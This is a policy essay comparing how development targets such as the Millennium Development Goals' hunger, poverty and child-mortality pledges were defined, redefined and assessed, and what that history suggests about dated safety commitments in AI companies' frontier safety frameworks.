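# What time-bound international development targets reveal about dated AI safety pledges

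## What a dated target is, in development and in AI safety

A dated target is a result that somebody promises to reach by a stated date. Governments have used such targets since 2000 to steer work on poverty, schooling and disease. The first set was the Millennium Development Goals, whose targets mostly fell due in 2015, followed by the Sustainable Development Goals, most of which fall due in 2030. More recently, AI companies have begun to attach dates to safety promises, such as publishing a risk policy by a certain month, and some of those dates have passed. The development targets have a longer record, which may help in judging what a dated AI safety promise is worth.

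### The parts of a target

A hypothetical town council promises at the start of 2020 to halve road injuries by 2025. The result it wants is fewer people hurt. The indicator, the quantity used to judge the target, is the number of injuries that police record in a year. The baseline, the value from which progress is measured, is the 200 injuries recorded in 2019. The deadline is 2025, the council is the responsible party, and the town's independent auditor is the judge. In 2025 the police record 110 injuries, so the council misses its target of 100.

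Now leave the roads exactly as they are and change one part at a time.

| Part | As promised | Changed to | Verdict in the same town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Halve all injuries | Halve serious injuries | Met: 40 fell to 19 |
| Indicator | Number of injuries | Injuries per 1,000 residents | Met: the town grew from 40,000 to 46,000 people, so the rate fell from 5.0 to 2.4 |
| Baseline | 2019 (200 injuries) | 2012 (230 injuries) | Met: half of 230 is 115 |
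| Deadline | 2025 | 2027 | Met: 97 injuries in 2027 |
| Responsible party | The council, for every road | The council, for the roads it runs | Met: without the national highway, 150 fell to 74 |
| Judge | The auditor | The council | "Substantially achieved": a 45 percent cut |

Several of these changes are defensible. A rate per resident is arguably the better measure in a growing town, and it seems harsh to blame a council for a highway it doesn't run. But the timing of the change matters. A council that picks the rate in 2020 has set itself a somewhat easier target, while one that picks it in 2026, when it already knows both figures, is choosing whether the target was met. So anyone checking a target needs all six parts as they stood on the day of the promise, but a headline like "halve road injuries by 2025" gives only the result and the deadline.

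The town also shows the difference between an outcome and an output. An outcome is the change people want, here fewer injuries, and an output is something produced to help achieve it, such as thirty new pedestrian crossings. Outputs are easier to promise because the council controls them, but it could put all thirty crossings on quiet streets and prevent no injuries.

Gaming means improving the indicator without improving what it is supposed to measure. If the police stop writing up minor injuries, the recorded number falls but nobody is safer. Choosing to count crossings because they are easy to count is a milder form of gaming. Redefinition means changing what counts as meeting the target. It is quiet when the headline wording stays the same and nobody announces the change where the target is stated. Re-dating means moving the deadline, or replacing an expired target with a similar one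 due later. Retirement means withdrawing a target without declaring it met or missed.

None of this shows whether the promise did any good. Injuries in the town were already falling, from 230 in 2012 to 200 in 2019, or a little over four a year. If that trend had continued, there would have been about 174 in 2025. This estimate of what would have happened without the target is called a counterfactual trend. Compared with it, 110 looks like a large improvement, even though the council missed its target. A council that had promised to get down to only 180 could have met its target by doing nothing. But the promise may not have caused the improvement, since a bypass that opened in 2022 might explain most of it.

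### The two sets of UN goals

Heads of state and government adopted the Millennium Declaration in New York in September 2000 (United Nations, 2000). Its best-known dated promises are in a single paragraph. Governments resolved to halve, by 2015, the proportion of the world's people living on less than a dollar a day and the proportion suffering from hunger. By the same year, they would cut maternal mortality by three quarters and deaths of children under five by two thirds, and make sure that every child could complete primary school. They also promised to significantly improve the lives of at least 100 million slum dwellers by 2020.

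The results and deadlines are clear enough, but the other parts are mostly missing. Governments promised to halve poverty without giving a baseline year. They gave a baseline only for the two mortality promises ("their current rates"). That paragraph also didn't assign any government a share of the work.

The list now known as the Millennium Development Goals came a year later. *The Declaration of the Millennium Development Goals* recounts how UN officials drew it up. Its author, McArthur, later worked on the UN Millennium Project, which advised Secretary-General Kofi Annan on reaching the goals. Annan asked one of his assistant secretaries-general, Michael Doyle, to extract the development commitments from the Millennium Declaration. Doyle's team, which included people from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and several UN agencies, found 18 commitments, labelled them targets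 and sorted them under eight goals.

Only 10 of the original 18 Millennium Development Goal targets were quantitative and had a deadline, so describing the goals as a set of dated numerical promises fits little more than half the list. Nine of the 10 fell due in 2015, and the slum target in 2020. Of the other eight, one was a broad promise about the environment and seven were in Goal 8, the "global partnership" covering trade, debt relief, aid, medicines and technology. The dated targets asked less of rich countries, because much of what those countries were supposed to contribute was in Goal 8, where no target had an explicit deadline.

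The United Nations published the list in 2001, with 48 indicators, as an annex to a longer plan for carrying out the Declaration. Officials explained there that targets should be few and "stable over time", reasoning that clear, stable numbers help to trigger action. They also made 1990 the normal baseline, which, by McArthur's account, made the targets less ambitious than a 2000 baseline would have. The UN Secretariat and the UN Development Programme coordinated the reporting, so the judge was separate from the individual governments, though it drew partly on documents those governments had written.

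Governments had agreed to the targets but not to the indicators, which technical staff chose and kept adjusting as data improved. McArthur stresses this difference because some governments objected to particular indicators, especially the one tracking aid as a share of national income. The difference also affected how each could be changed. The 2006 revision, which added three targets and reworded an existing one, for a total of 21, rested on an agreement among governments at a world summit the year before, whereas a working group of experts could change an indicator. The indicators also mixed outcomes with outputs. Under the target for child deaths, the United Nations listed both the under-five mortality rate, an outcome, and the proportion of one-year-olds immunised against measles, an output.

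The Sustainable Development Goals succeeded the Millennium list. Governments adopted them on 25 September 2015 in the United Nations' *Transforming our world* (2015), and they took effect on 1 January 2016. There are 17 goals and 169 targets, eight times as many targets as the Millennium list had at its longest and far from "few in number". They apply to rich and poor countries alike and extend to inequality, peace and the natural environment. Governments declared that the new goals would complete what the old ones had not achieved, so part of the new list repeats the old one with later dates. They also left open what each country is obliged to do, since each carries out the agenda "taking into account different national realities, capacities and levels of development".

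Governments agreed on 169 targets before they had agreed how to measure whether they had met them. According to the UN Statistics Division, the General Assembly adopted the indicators on 6 July 2017, eighteen months after the targets took effect. The list in the Division's *SDG Indicators* now has 234 different indicators, and statisticians have refined it nearly every year, most recently in March 2026. These changes could be routine, and a public log of them is much better than none.

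### Frontier safety frameworks and capability triggers

In AI, "frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from those models, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research beyond anyone's ability to supervise it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had done so by December 2025.

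In a typical framework, the company lists the capabilities that would concern it, how it will test for them, and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve included provisions for updates, which let each company change its own commitments.

These policies began as voluntary documents, but the law now requires some of what they contain. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. The California State Assembly's analysis describes these developers as having exceptional computing power and more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI (2026) responded with a separate public document for Californian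 and European rules, while keeping its older policy as the foundation. Companies can't drop the yearly review by editing their policies, but they still define the thresholds themselves.

These frameworks rely mostly on capability triggers rather than dates. A capability trigger makes a safeguard due when a model reaches a stated ability, whatever the date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, Anthropic similarly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Neither promise names a year, so the safeguards could be due next month or never, depending on when, if ever, a model reaches the stated ability.

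It makes sense to build promises this way because a model becomes dangerous when it gains certain abilities, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. A safeguard due in 2028 would come too late for a model that becomes dangerous in 2027. This problem didn't arise for the Millennium targets, because the children they were meant to save were already dying in 2000.

But a date has the great advantage that anyone can see when it has passed. With a capability trigger, somebody has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, usually the company that the trigger would constrain. That decision can be hard even for a company acting in good faith. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include that automation. The doubling could be measured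 against the pace of earlier progress, or against the pace that progress would now have without AI tools. Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 to make clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without those tools. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This is the same baseline problem the town had, and using a trigger does not avoid it.

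Some companies use a more precise indicator. Magic, which builds coding models, committed to having a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations in place once its models score 50 percent on a public programming test. That threshold is easy to check, but a programming score may be a poor measure of dangers such as biological weapons.

Other companies combine calendar intervals with measured triggers. METR quotes the Korean company Naver as aiming to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has risen sixfold. Microsoft checks its models at least every six months. Anthropic's 2025 rule called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) or after six months' worth of later improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for those improvements because it had no good way to measure them, which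 shows that a date can stand in for an indicator that doesn't exist yet.

Anthropic's current policy keeps a table of capability thresholds and adds scheduled duties, mainly a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also provides for a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which the company calls "not hard commitments" and against which it grades its own progress. Those who make AI pledges usually judge for themselves whether they have met them. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers will assess whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good.

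### Three questions for every case

We found no study that directly compares dated AI safety pledges with development targets. We therefore make the comparison ourselves, using evidence that others gathered for other purposes, so it should be treated with caution. We ask the same three questions about each case.

Researchers can test whether a development target changed behaviour by comparing outcomes in many countries over many years with the trend expected without the target. AI pledges rarely come with a series of data from which to project such a trend, so researchers have to rely on cruder evidence: what a company did as the date approached, whether it had already planned to do it, and whether companies that made no such promise did the same.

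Development targets for deaths or school places can be gamed with misleading statistics. For AI pledges, the indicator is often just whether a document exists, so a company can meet the target on time with a document that has little substance.

Whether the target was redefined is usually the easiest of the three questions to answer, provided that somebody has kept the old wording. Anthropic publishes a changelog that covers nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and has committed to posting each new version no later than the day it takes effect. A reader can compare the versions to see what each required of the company.

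## Halving hunger and extreme poverty by 2015

Governments promised to halve hunger by 2015 before the Millennium Development Goals existed. At the World Food Summit in Rome in November 1996, hosted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), they pledged to cut the number of undernourished people "to half their present level" by 2015. More than 800 million people were undernourished at the time, according to FAO's *Rome Declaration on World Food Security*. The delegates also planned a mid-term review of whether they could reach the target five years early, in 2010.

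Four years later, the Millennium Declaration promised to halve the *proportion* of people who were hungry and the proportion living on less than a dollar a day. For the Millennium Development Goals, UN officials measured progress from 1990, and their progress reports gave the proportions only for people in developing countries. All three versions could be described as "halve hunger by 2015", but each was easier to meet than the one before.

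The philosopher Thomas Pogge and the anthropologist Jason Hickel have done the most to draw attention to these changes. Both think governments and UN agencies weakened the promise and hid that they had done so. Their arithmetic is mostly correct, but their accusation of concealment is fair for some of the changes and quite unfair for others.

### How many people could stay hungry or poor

Halving the proportion of people in hunger or poverty leaves half the starting number, scaled up for population growth. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 people are hungry and the population grows to 1,200, halving the proportion from 10 to 5 percent leaves 60 people hungry, whereas halving the number leaves 50.

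The calculations are valid only if they use estimates that an agency published together, because agencies keep revising their figures for past years. *The true extent of global poverty and hunger* (Hickel, 2016) shows that FAO put the number of hungry people in developing countries around 1990 at 816 million in its 2001 report, 824 million in 2004 and 980 million in 2012. Taking the baseline from one report and the latest count from another can therefore change the apparent rise or fall in hunger by 100 million people.

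Pogge's 2010 brief, *Millions Killed by Clever Dilution of Our Promise*, uses World Bank estimates from 2008 for extreme poverty throughout. They cover people living on less than $1.25 a day at 2005 prices.

1. Halve the number, starting in 1996. There were 1,656 million extremely poor people that year, so the ceiling for 2015 is 828 million.
2. Halve the proportion of the world's people, starting in 2000. There were 1,665 million extremely poor people, or 27.2 percent of the world. Half of that is 13.6 percent, which comes to 993 million of the people expected to be alive in 2015.
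3. Halve the proportion in developing countries, starting in 1990. There were 1,813 million extremely poor people, or 43.8 percent of the population of those countries. Half of that is 21.9 percent. The population would be 46 percent larger by 2015, so the ceiling is 1,324 million.

FAO's *The State of Food Insecurity in the World 2006* (2006) gives consistent figures for the number of hungry people in developing countries: 823 million in 1990–92, 797 million in 1995–97 and 820 million in 2001–03. The Rome goal was to halve the number from its "present level". The 1995–97 figure is the closest to that level, and halving it gives a target of 399 million. FAO used 1990–92 as the baseline instead, which gave a target of 412 million. It calculated a target of 585 million for the Millennium Development Goal.

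FAO gave no ceiling on the number of hungry people under the Declaration's wording, but a rough one can be calculated from its figures. Interpolating between them gives about 846 million hungry people worldwide in 2000, including some 34 million outside the developing countries. Halving the worldwide total and scaling it up for world population growth of 19 percent gives a ceiling of about 505 million.

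| Wording | Hungry people allowed in 2015 | Extremely poor people allowed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, 1996: halve the number | 399 million in developing countries (412 million from FAO's baseline) | 828 million, had the pledge covered poverty |
| Declaration, 2000: halve the world proportion | About 505 million | 993 million |
| Development Goal: halve the proportion in developing countries from 1990 | 585 million | 1,324 million |

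The pattern changes little with the edition of the data used. Pogge, in *The Hunger Games*, uses a mixture of sources and gets ceilings of 395, 492 and 600 million hungry people, while Hickel gets 420, 502 and 591 million.

No government ever promised to reduce extreme poverty to 828 million people, because the Rome pledge was about hunger. Pogge applied the Rome formula to poverty data to make the three wordings comparable, though he writes as if governments had promised the result. An article in Project Syndicate (2010) then mistook the figure for a ceiling on *undernourished* people and set it beside the 1,324 million in extreme poverty. The Rome delegates believed that a little over 800 million people were hungry, so a ceiling of 828 million would have required almost no reduction.

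Pogge then argues that the difference between the first and last poverty ceilings, 496 million people, means about 6 million additional deaths a year. He doesn't show the calculation, but spreading the 18 million annual deaths he attributes to poverty evenly over the 1,377 million people who were extremely poor in 2005 gives a similar figure for 496 million people. His inference seems much too hasty, because a weaker promise leads to more deaths only if governments would have done more under the stronger one, and it is far from obvious that they would have.

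### What counting from 1990 did

Setting the baseline at 1990 instead of 2000 added ten years of population growth, which made it easier to halve the proportion of people who were poor or hungry. The earlier baseline also included progress that had already happened, most of it in China.

The World Bank estimates that Pogge used show that the number of extremely poor people in China fell by 264 million during the 1990s. The worldwide number fell by only about 148 million, from 1,813 to 1,665 million, so the number outside China must have risen by more than 100 million. The decade was bad for most poor countries taken together, but it counted as progress towards the goal because the baseline was 1990.

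To keep the promise as worded in the Declaration, governments had to reduce the number of extremely poor people by 672 million between 2000 and 2015. With the 1990 baseline and the narrower population, they had to reduce it by only 341 million, about half as much. In 2002, Secretary-General Kofi Annan reported that East Asia and the Pacific had met the poverty target in 1999, a year before governments adopted it.

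The pattern was similar for hunger. Hickel calculates that China accounted for 73 percent of the reduction in hunger that the UN claimed, and that about 70 percent of China's gains came in the 1990s. By these figures, roughly half of the progress credited to the goals took place in China before the goals existed.

Pogge's 2003 lecture, *The First UN Millennium Development Goal*, uses an older set of poverty data to separate the effects of the two changes. Moving the baseline from 2000 to 1990 raised the ceiling from 694 to 883 million people, and counting only developing countries raised it further to 937 million. The earlier baseline therefore accounts for nearly four fifths of the loosening.

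### The case for the new wordings

A proportion is a sensible measure when populations are growing. A country whose population doubles would have to cut its rate of hunger by three quarters to halve the number of hungry people, which is a harsh standard for the countries with the most young families to feed. Pogge accepts this. He says he doesn't mind whether governments promise a number or a proportion, but he objects to their switching from one to the other while still describing the goal as halving.

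The switch from number to proportion was quiet at first. The United Nations Declaration openly used the word "proportion", but governments didn't mention there that they had promised something harder in Rome. In 2006 FAO compared the two targets in a box near the front of its hunger report and plotted both paths on one graph. It called Rome "the more ambitious of the two" and calculated that the Development Goal would leave 173 million more people hungry than the Rome target. At a food summit in 2009, governments restated both goals in a single sentence of their declaration, *World Summit on Food Security*. The Rome target was never formally replaced, but it got much less publicity.

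The Declaration had no baseline for poverty or hunger, so officials had to choose one before they could track a halving. In the 2001 list of goals, the United Nations explained that it chose 1990 because the big UN conferences of the 1990s had used the same year. The targets themselves include the dates ("between 1990 and 2015"). That December, the UN General Assembly's *Follow-up to the outcome of the Millennium Summit* (2002) recommended the plan containing the list as a "useful guide". Governments had the document in front of them and welcomed it, but they did not vote for 1990 itself.

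McArthur adds two reasons for the 1990 baseline, both from people who worked on the goals. Statisticians warned that many countries wouldn't have figures for 2000 for several years, so a 1990 baseline let monitoring begin sooner. Officials, who wanted goals that countries could reach, also judged that 1990 fitted past trends better and would put less pressure on world leaders. The first is a good reason to start with 1990 figures but a weaker one to keep them after the 2000 figures had arrived. The second amounts to an admission that officials chose 1990 partly because it made the target easier. McArthur acknowledges this and grants that an ordinary reader of the Declaration would assume a start in 2000. The only reason in the 2001 document is the precedent of the earlier conferences.

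Officials changed the baseline for poverty and hunger openly but gave incomplete reasons. The change for deaths of mothers and young children was worse, because it replaced a baseline that governments had set. In the paragraph where officials chose 1990, they didn't mention that it conflicted with the governments' baseline.

The restriction to developing countries was the least noticeable of the three changes. In its 2001 list, the United Nations still wrote of "the proportion of people" with no limit on where they lived. It introduced the limit in its progress reports, where it tracked the proportion of people in the developing world. There is a practical case for the restriction, because extreme poverty in rich countries was negligible and nearly all the hungry people in FAO's count lived in developing ones. But the change made the target easier to meet, and someone who read only the target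 would not know about it.

FAO also backdated the baseline of the Rome goal. In the foreword to the 2006 report, its director-general wrote that leaders had promised to halve hunger "from the 1990 level", when their words were "their present level". The change may well have been innocent, because nobody had an estimate for 1996 when the summit took place. It raised the target's ceiling on the number of hungry people by only about 13 million.

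### How FAO changed its count of hunger

FAO calculates the number of undernourished people rather than asking people whether they have eaten. It estimates how much food energy is available in each country, makes an assumption about how unevenly people share it, and calculates how many fall below a minimum. The minimum is what a person needs for a sedentary life, between about 1,650 and 1,900 calories a day, depending mainly on the average height of the population. Someone counts as undernourished only if the shortage lasts more than a year.

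In June 2009, after a surge in food prices, FAO announced that the number of undernourished people had passed one billion for the first time. The target looked hopeless. Then in 2012, with three years left, FAO introduced a new method and applied it to every year back to 1990. Pogge sets the old and new figures for developing regions side by side, in millions:

| Period | Old method | Method introduced in 2012 |
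|---|---|---|
| 1990–92 | 833 | 980 |
| 2000–02 | 821 | 905 |
| 2005–07 | 839 | 870 |
| 2009 | 1,007 | 853 |
| 2010 | 910 | 852 |

FAO's recount turned a rising trend in hunger into a falling one, and the food crisis no longer showed in the figures. Pogge counts this as a further loosening of the target, because a higher starting figure raised the ceiling for 2015 from 600 to 705 million people. That comparison is a bit misleading, since the two ceilings come from different counting methods. Progress toward the target is a more useful measure. Between 1990 and 2010, the proportion of hungry people in developing countries fell by about 20 percent under the old method and by 40 percent under the new one, which was exactly on schedule for a 50 percent cut over 25 years.

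According to Hickel, FAO dropped the forecasting model behind the 2009 figure and adopted new estimates of population, food supplies and wasted food, along with a different formula for how people share food. It also used new data on heights, which lowered the calorie thresholds. The thresholds came down more for recent years than for the early 1990s, so this change alone would make hunger appear to fall faster. But lower thresholds should reduce the count in every year, and the figure for 1990–92 rose by almost 150 million, so some of the other revisions must have raised it substantially.

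FAO says it revised its method because commentators had begun to doubt its figures after the jump in 2009. The Committee on World Food Security, an intergovernmental body, asked FAO to organise a technical meeting, held in September 2011, and the revisions followed. Hickel sees this as a sign that powerful parties disliked the rising numbers and got the method changed. Pogge thinks the aim was to protect the reputation of free-market globalisation before the final assessment in 2015.

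Neither of them has direct evidence of such a motive, and FAO had decent reasons for what it did. The one billion figure was a projection, and an agency that loses confidence in a forecasting model should stop using it. Better data on waste, heights and population are worth using whenever they become available. FAO published a detailed explanation and recalculated the baseline with the same method as the latest figures, as it should have. It also conceded that the new method doesn't capture short price shocks.

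But that concession is rather damaging, because it means FAO ended up with an indicator that could not register the worst food price shock during the life of the target. FAO also changed the measure in the 22nd year of a 25-year exercise, when everyone could see which version gave the more favorable result. That timing invites suspicion even if every technical decision was sound. FAO made the revision openly and explained its reasons, but it could have avoided much of the trouble by publishing the old series next to the new one until 2015.

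Both critics also object that the definition of hunger is far too narrow. FAO counts people as undernourished only if, for at least a year, they get fewer calories than an office worker needs. Pogge points out that a rickshaw driver can't meet this standard, because he would die within the year if he ate that little and kept working. The standard also excludes people who go hungry for eleven months and people who get enough calories but too little iron or vitamin A. In an annex to its own 2012 report, FAO estimated that about 1.5 billion people lacked enough food for normal activity, nearly twice the official figure. This is a serious criticism of what the target measured, but it isn't an example of redefinition, because most of these limits were part of FAO's approach all along.

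### The moving poverty line

The dollar-a-day figure came from the economist Martin Ravallion, who noticed in 1990 that the national poverty lines of several very poor countries clustered around that value. The World Bank adopted it as an international poverty line. To apply the line in each country, the Bank converts dollars into local money using purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates adjusted for price differences between countries. It recalculates the line when new price surveys come in.

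The World Bank's first international poverty line was $1.02 a day at 1985 prices. The Bank changed it to $1.08 at 1993 prices in 2000 and to $1.25 at 2005 prices in 2008. It changed the line again to $1.90 in 2015, $2.15 in 2022, and $3.00 at 2021 prices in June 2025.

These changes can alter which countries appear poorer than others. In the 2003 lecture, Pogge gives two cases in which the Bank used the same household surveys before and after the switch to $1.08. Turkmenistan's poverty rate rose from 4.9 to 20.9 percent, and South Africa's fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent. The global trend the Bank reported also reversed. Shortly before the switch, it had said that the number of people living on a dollar a day was rising and would reach 1.9 billion by 2015. In 2001 its president announced that the number of poor people had fallen by 200 million since 1980.

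Pogge also objects that $1.08 in 1993 bought about a fifth less in the United States than a dollar had in 1985, so the Bank had lowered the line while seeming to raise it. The reply is that the line estimates what the poorest countries themselves regard as poverty and was never supposed to follow American prices. The Bank's economists considered the later $1.25 line roughly equivalent to the one it replaced. This does not answer Pogge's deeper objection that a person living exactly on the line could not have afforded an adequate diet. By his calculation, the cheapest such diet in the United States cost about $3 a day in 1993. He would rather define poverty by the cost of a fixed set of necessities, which would at least stop the count from jumping with each new price survey.

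Hickel argues that moving the poverty line to $1.25 made the trend look better, since it increased the apparent fall in poverty between 1990 and 2005 from 316 million people to 437 million. However, it also added some 430 million people to the total. If that addition applies to 2005, the change made almost no difference to progress towards halving poverty, because the number of poor people fell by about 25 percent under the old line (from roughly 1,263 to 947 million) and by 24 percent under the new one (from 1,813 to 1,377 million).

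Hickel's claim that only the $1.25 line shows any progress has a similar problem. At $5 a day he counts 4.3 billion poor people, about 500 million more than in 1990. But the world's population grew from about 5.3 billion to 7 billion between 1990 and 2010, so the share of people below that line fell from roughly 72 to 62 percent. Half a billion more people in poverty is terrible. Whether the overall change counts as progress depends on whether we measure the number of poor people or their proportion, which is also how the Rome target differed from the Declaration's.

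The Bank changed the line openly, publishing each new one. The 2025 revision raised its count of extremely poor people by more than 100 million, which isn't what one would expect from an institution trying to make its figures look good. The UN was less careful about the target. The original text was "less than $1 a day", but a later copy of the list, DVV International's *Millennium Development Goals (excerpt)*, has "less than $1.25 a day" and doesn't explain the change. The new amount came from a new way of comparing prices, but a reader could easily take it for a more generous standard or a correction for inflation.

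### The results in 2015

The UN reported that extreme poverty in developing countries fell from 47 percent in 1990 to 14 percent in 2015. Those countries had about 6 billion people, so around 850 million were still extremely poor. That is well below the 993 million allowed by the Declaration and not far above the 828 million that Pogge derived from Rome, though the comparison is rough because the estimate is more recent than his ceilings. The world would probably have met the poverty target even without the 1990 baseline and the narrower population, although Pogge had good reason to worry about them in 2010.

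The redefinitions mattered more for hunger than for extreme poverty. By FAO's final figures, the proportion of hungry people in developing countries fell from 23.3 to 12.9 percent, a drop of 45 percent, while their number fell from 991 to 780 million, a drop of only 21 percent. In its 2015 report, FAO wrote that the developing regions had missed the target "by a small margin". On its data portal, it wrote that the target had "not quite been reached" but that "in broad terms the objective is considered achieved". Treating a 45 percent cut as achieving a target of 50 percent may be the plainest redefinition of all, because it came after the result was known. According to UN News' *Joint UN report says rate of world hunger dropping* (2015), 72 of the 129 countries that the UN monitored met the Millennium target of halving the proportion of hungry people, and 29 met the earlier Rome target of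 halving their number.

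## Child deaths, and whether the 2015 deadline sped up progress

UN estimates used in *Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2017) put the death rate among children under five in developing countries at 100 per 1,000 births in 1990 and 47 in 2015. Governments therefore missed the target of cutting the rate by two thirds, to about 33. Annual deaths of young children still fell by more than half, from 12.5 million in 1990 to 5.9 million in 2015.

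It is harder to say how much of that improvement came from the target. Child deaths had been falling for decades and would probably have kept falling even if heads of government had not agreed to the target in 2000. Researchers have to estimate how many children would have died without it, and they disagree partly because their methods differ.

### Extending the old trend

As with the town's road injuries, researchers usually compare the result with a counterfactual trend, which extends the earlier pace of progress to the deadline. In a hypothetical country, 200 of every 1,000 children died in 1990. The rate fell by 1 percent a year until 1995, 3 percent a year until 2000, and 4 percent a year after that. It reached 190 in 1995, 163 in 2000 and 89 in 2015, missing the target of 67.

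Whether child deaths fell faster after 2000 than before depends on which earlier years we use to project the trend, and on whether we measure the yearly fall as a percentage or as a number of deaths.

| Earlier trend | Expected rate in 2015 | What the actual rate of 89 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000, percent per year | 121 | A large acceleration |
| 1990–2000, deaths per 1,000 births per year | 108 | A moderate acceleration |
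| 1995–2000, percent per year | 103 | A smaller acceleration |
| 1995–2000, deaths per 1,000 births per year | 83 | A slowdown |

The result also depends on the break year, which divides "before" from "after". The table uses 2000, but the biggest change in this country came in 1995. Fixing the break at 2000 and averaging over the whole decade before it would therefore credit the goals with some of the change that began in 1995. If an analyst let the data pick a single break year instead, it would fall in the late 1990s, and the analyst might conclude that the goals came too late to have caused the acceleration.

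McArthur and Rasmussen have a good reason for using percentages. Basic vaccines might cut a death rate by a fifth from 200 to 160, but the same percentage cut from 10 to 8 probably takes sophisticated newborn care. A country that keeps removing the same number of deaths each year is therefore doing something harder each time, so the slowdown in the last row shouldn't count for much.

### Faster progress in the poorest countries

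McArthur and Rasmussen applied this method to 154 developing countries, of which 65 were low-income and 89 middle-income in 2000. They counted the countries that sped up, tested whether the average country's pace had changed by more than chance would explain, and calculated how many people survived who would have died had the earlier trend continued. Where they had the data, they made these comparisons against two earlier periods, 1990–2000 and 1996–2001. The second is usually the stricter test because it leaves out the early 1990s, when progress was unusually slow.

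Child deaths fell faster after 2000 in 56 of the 65 low-income countries, and in 42 of those the annual rate of decline rose by at least one percentage point. The decline sped up in only 38 of the 89 middle-income countries. The average annual decline rose from 2.0 to 4.3 percent in low-income countries and from 1.2 to 4.0 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Both increases shrink under the stricter test but remain statistically significant. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the decline slowed from 3.8 to 2.9 percent a year.

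The choice of baseline can decide whether a region's progress appears to have sped up after the goals. In Europe and Central Asia, the yearly fall rose from 3.5 percent in the 1990s to 5.2 percent afterwards. But it had already reached 5.1 percent by 1996–2001, so almost none of the acceleration came after the goals.

The number of children who survived was 17.3 million higher than the trend for the whole of the 1990s implied, or 8.8 million higher than the 1996–2001 trend implied. Of those 8.8 million, over 7 million were in sub-Saharan Africa and fewer than 2 million were in China and India together. Unlike the fall in extreme poverty, the acceleration in child survival did not owe much to China.

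The results for other goals were mixed:

| Measure | Target in developing countries | Average yearly progress in low-income countries, before and after 2000 | Result compared with the earlier trend, all developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child deaths | Missed | 2.0 to 4.3 percent | 8.8–17.3 million lives saved |
| Maternal deaths | Missed | 2.1 to 3.4 percent | 0.4–0.6 million lives saved |
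| Primary school completion | Missed | 0.5 to 1.7 points | 59–111 million more people finished |
| Hunger | Narrowly missed | 0.4 to 0.8 points | 100–169 million more people hungry |
| Sanitation | Missed | 0.5 to 0.6 points | 19 million more people with access |
| Drinking water | Met | 0.7 to 0.8 points | 99 million fewer people with access |
| Extreme poverty | Met | Too few countries with data | 471–610 million fewer people poor |

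The hunger row looks contradictory because the country average gives Niger the same weight as India. Progress sped up in most countries with data but slowed in India and China, whose populations are so large that the total came out worse than the earlier trend.

McArthur and Rasmussen's best-known figure is a total of 21.0 to 29.7 million lives saved. The journal version, *Change of pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen 2018), gives a range of 20.9 to 30.3 million. Nearly 12 million of those lives don't come from a comparison with an earlier trend. Of these, 8.7 million is an estimate of the AIDS deaths that treatment prevented, and 3.1 million is an estimate that assumes tuberculosis deaths would have stayed at their 2001 level. Both estimates are reasonable, but only the figures for children and mothers, some 9 to 18 million lives, measure acceleration.

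### An acceleration that began before the goals

Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, came to a much less favorable conclusion. For each of 19 indicators, he fitted a trend with one break, trying every year from 1992 to 2008 and keeping the one that fitted best, rather than fixing the break at 2000. A cause has to come before its effect, so he ruled out the goals as the cause of any acceleration that began in 2000 or earlier.

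Across all developing countries, ten of the 19 indicators showed no significant change of pace. Six sped up in 2000 or earlier, two slowed down, and only one, debt payments, improved faster after 2000. Friedman repeated the analysis for the poorest countries alone, and again without the countries that disproportionately influenced the results. At most three indicators sped up after 2000 in any version. The fall in child deaths sped up around 2000 in developing countries as a whole and around 1997 in the poorest ones.

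Friedman suggests that the goals brought together causes that governments and aid agencies had already taken on. The World Summit for Children had set ten-year goals for children's health in 1990, and UN agencies and the World Bank launched a campaign to halve malaria in 1998. He also tested nine measures outside the goals, such as food production and military spending, and none of them sped up in the late 1990s. That fits his explanation, though he chose those nine largely because the data were available.

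The two studies largely agree on the facts about child deaths. McArthur and Rasmussen also find that progress was slowest in the mid-1990s and had begun to recover before 2000. They object that a break year shows when the pace changed but not how fast it became. In low-income countries, child deaths fell by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1975 to 2000 and by 3.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2015. A simple recovery from a bad decade would have returned these countries to their old pace, but the new pace was about twice as fast.

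This is strong evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show that the goals were responsible. Whatever raised the pace in 1997 may also have kept it up. Friedman accepts that the goals could have sustained an acceleration already under way, or prevented a slowdown.

The wider disagreement comes more from what they measured. Friedman's data ended in 2010, and he had too little data to test maternal deaths, hunger or school completion, all of which improved faster in the average low-income country. For AIDS he used the share of people infected, which is a poor measure of success once treatment exists, because treatment keeps people alive who remain infected. McArthur and Rasmussen looked at treatment and deaths instead.

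It is also hard to tell an acceleration in 1999 from one in 2001, because many of the yearly figures are interpolations between surveys, as Friedman acknowledges, and the UN later revised its estimates heavily. For example, it lowered its figure for child deaths in 2009 from 66 per 1,000 births to 58. The 1997 date for the poorest countries is harder to attribute to imprecise data.

### Aid, growth and new health programmes

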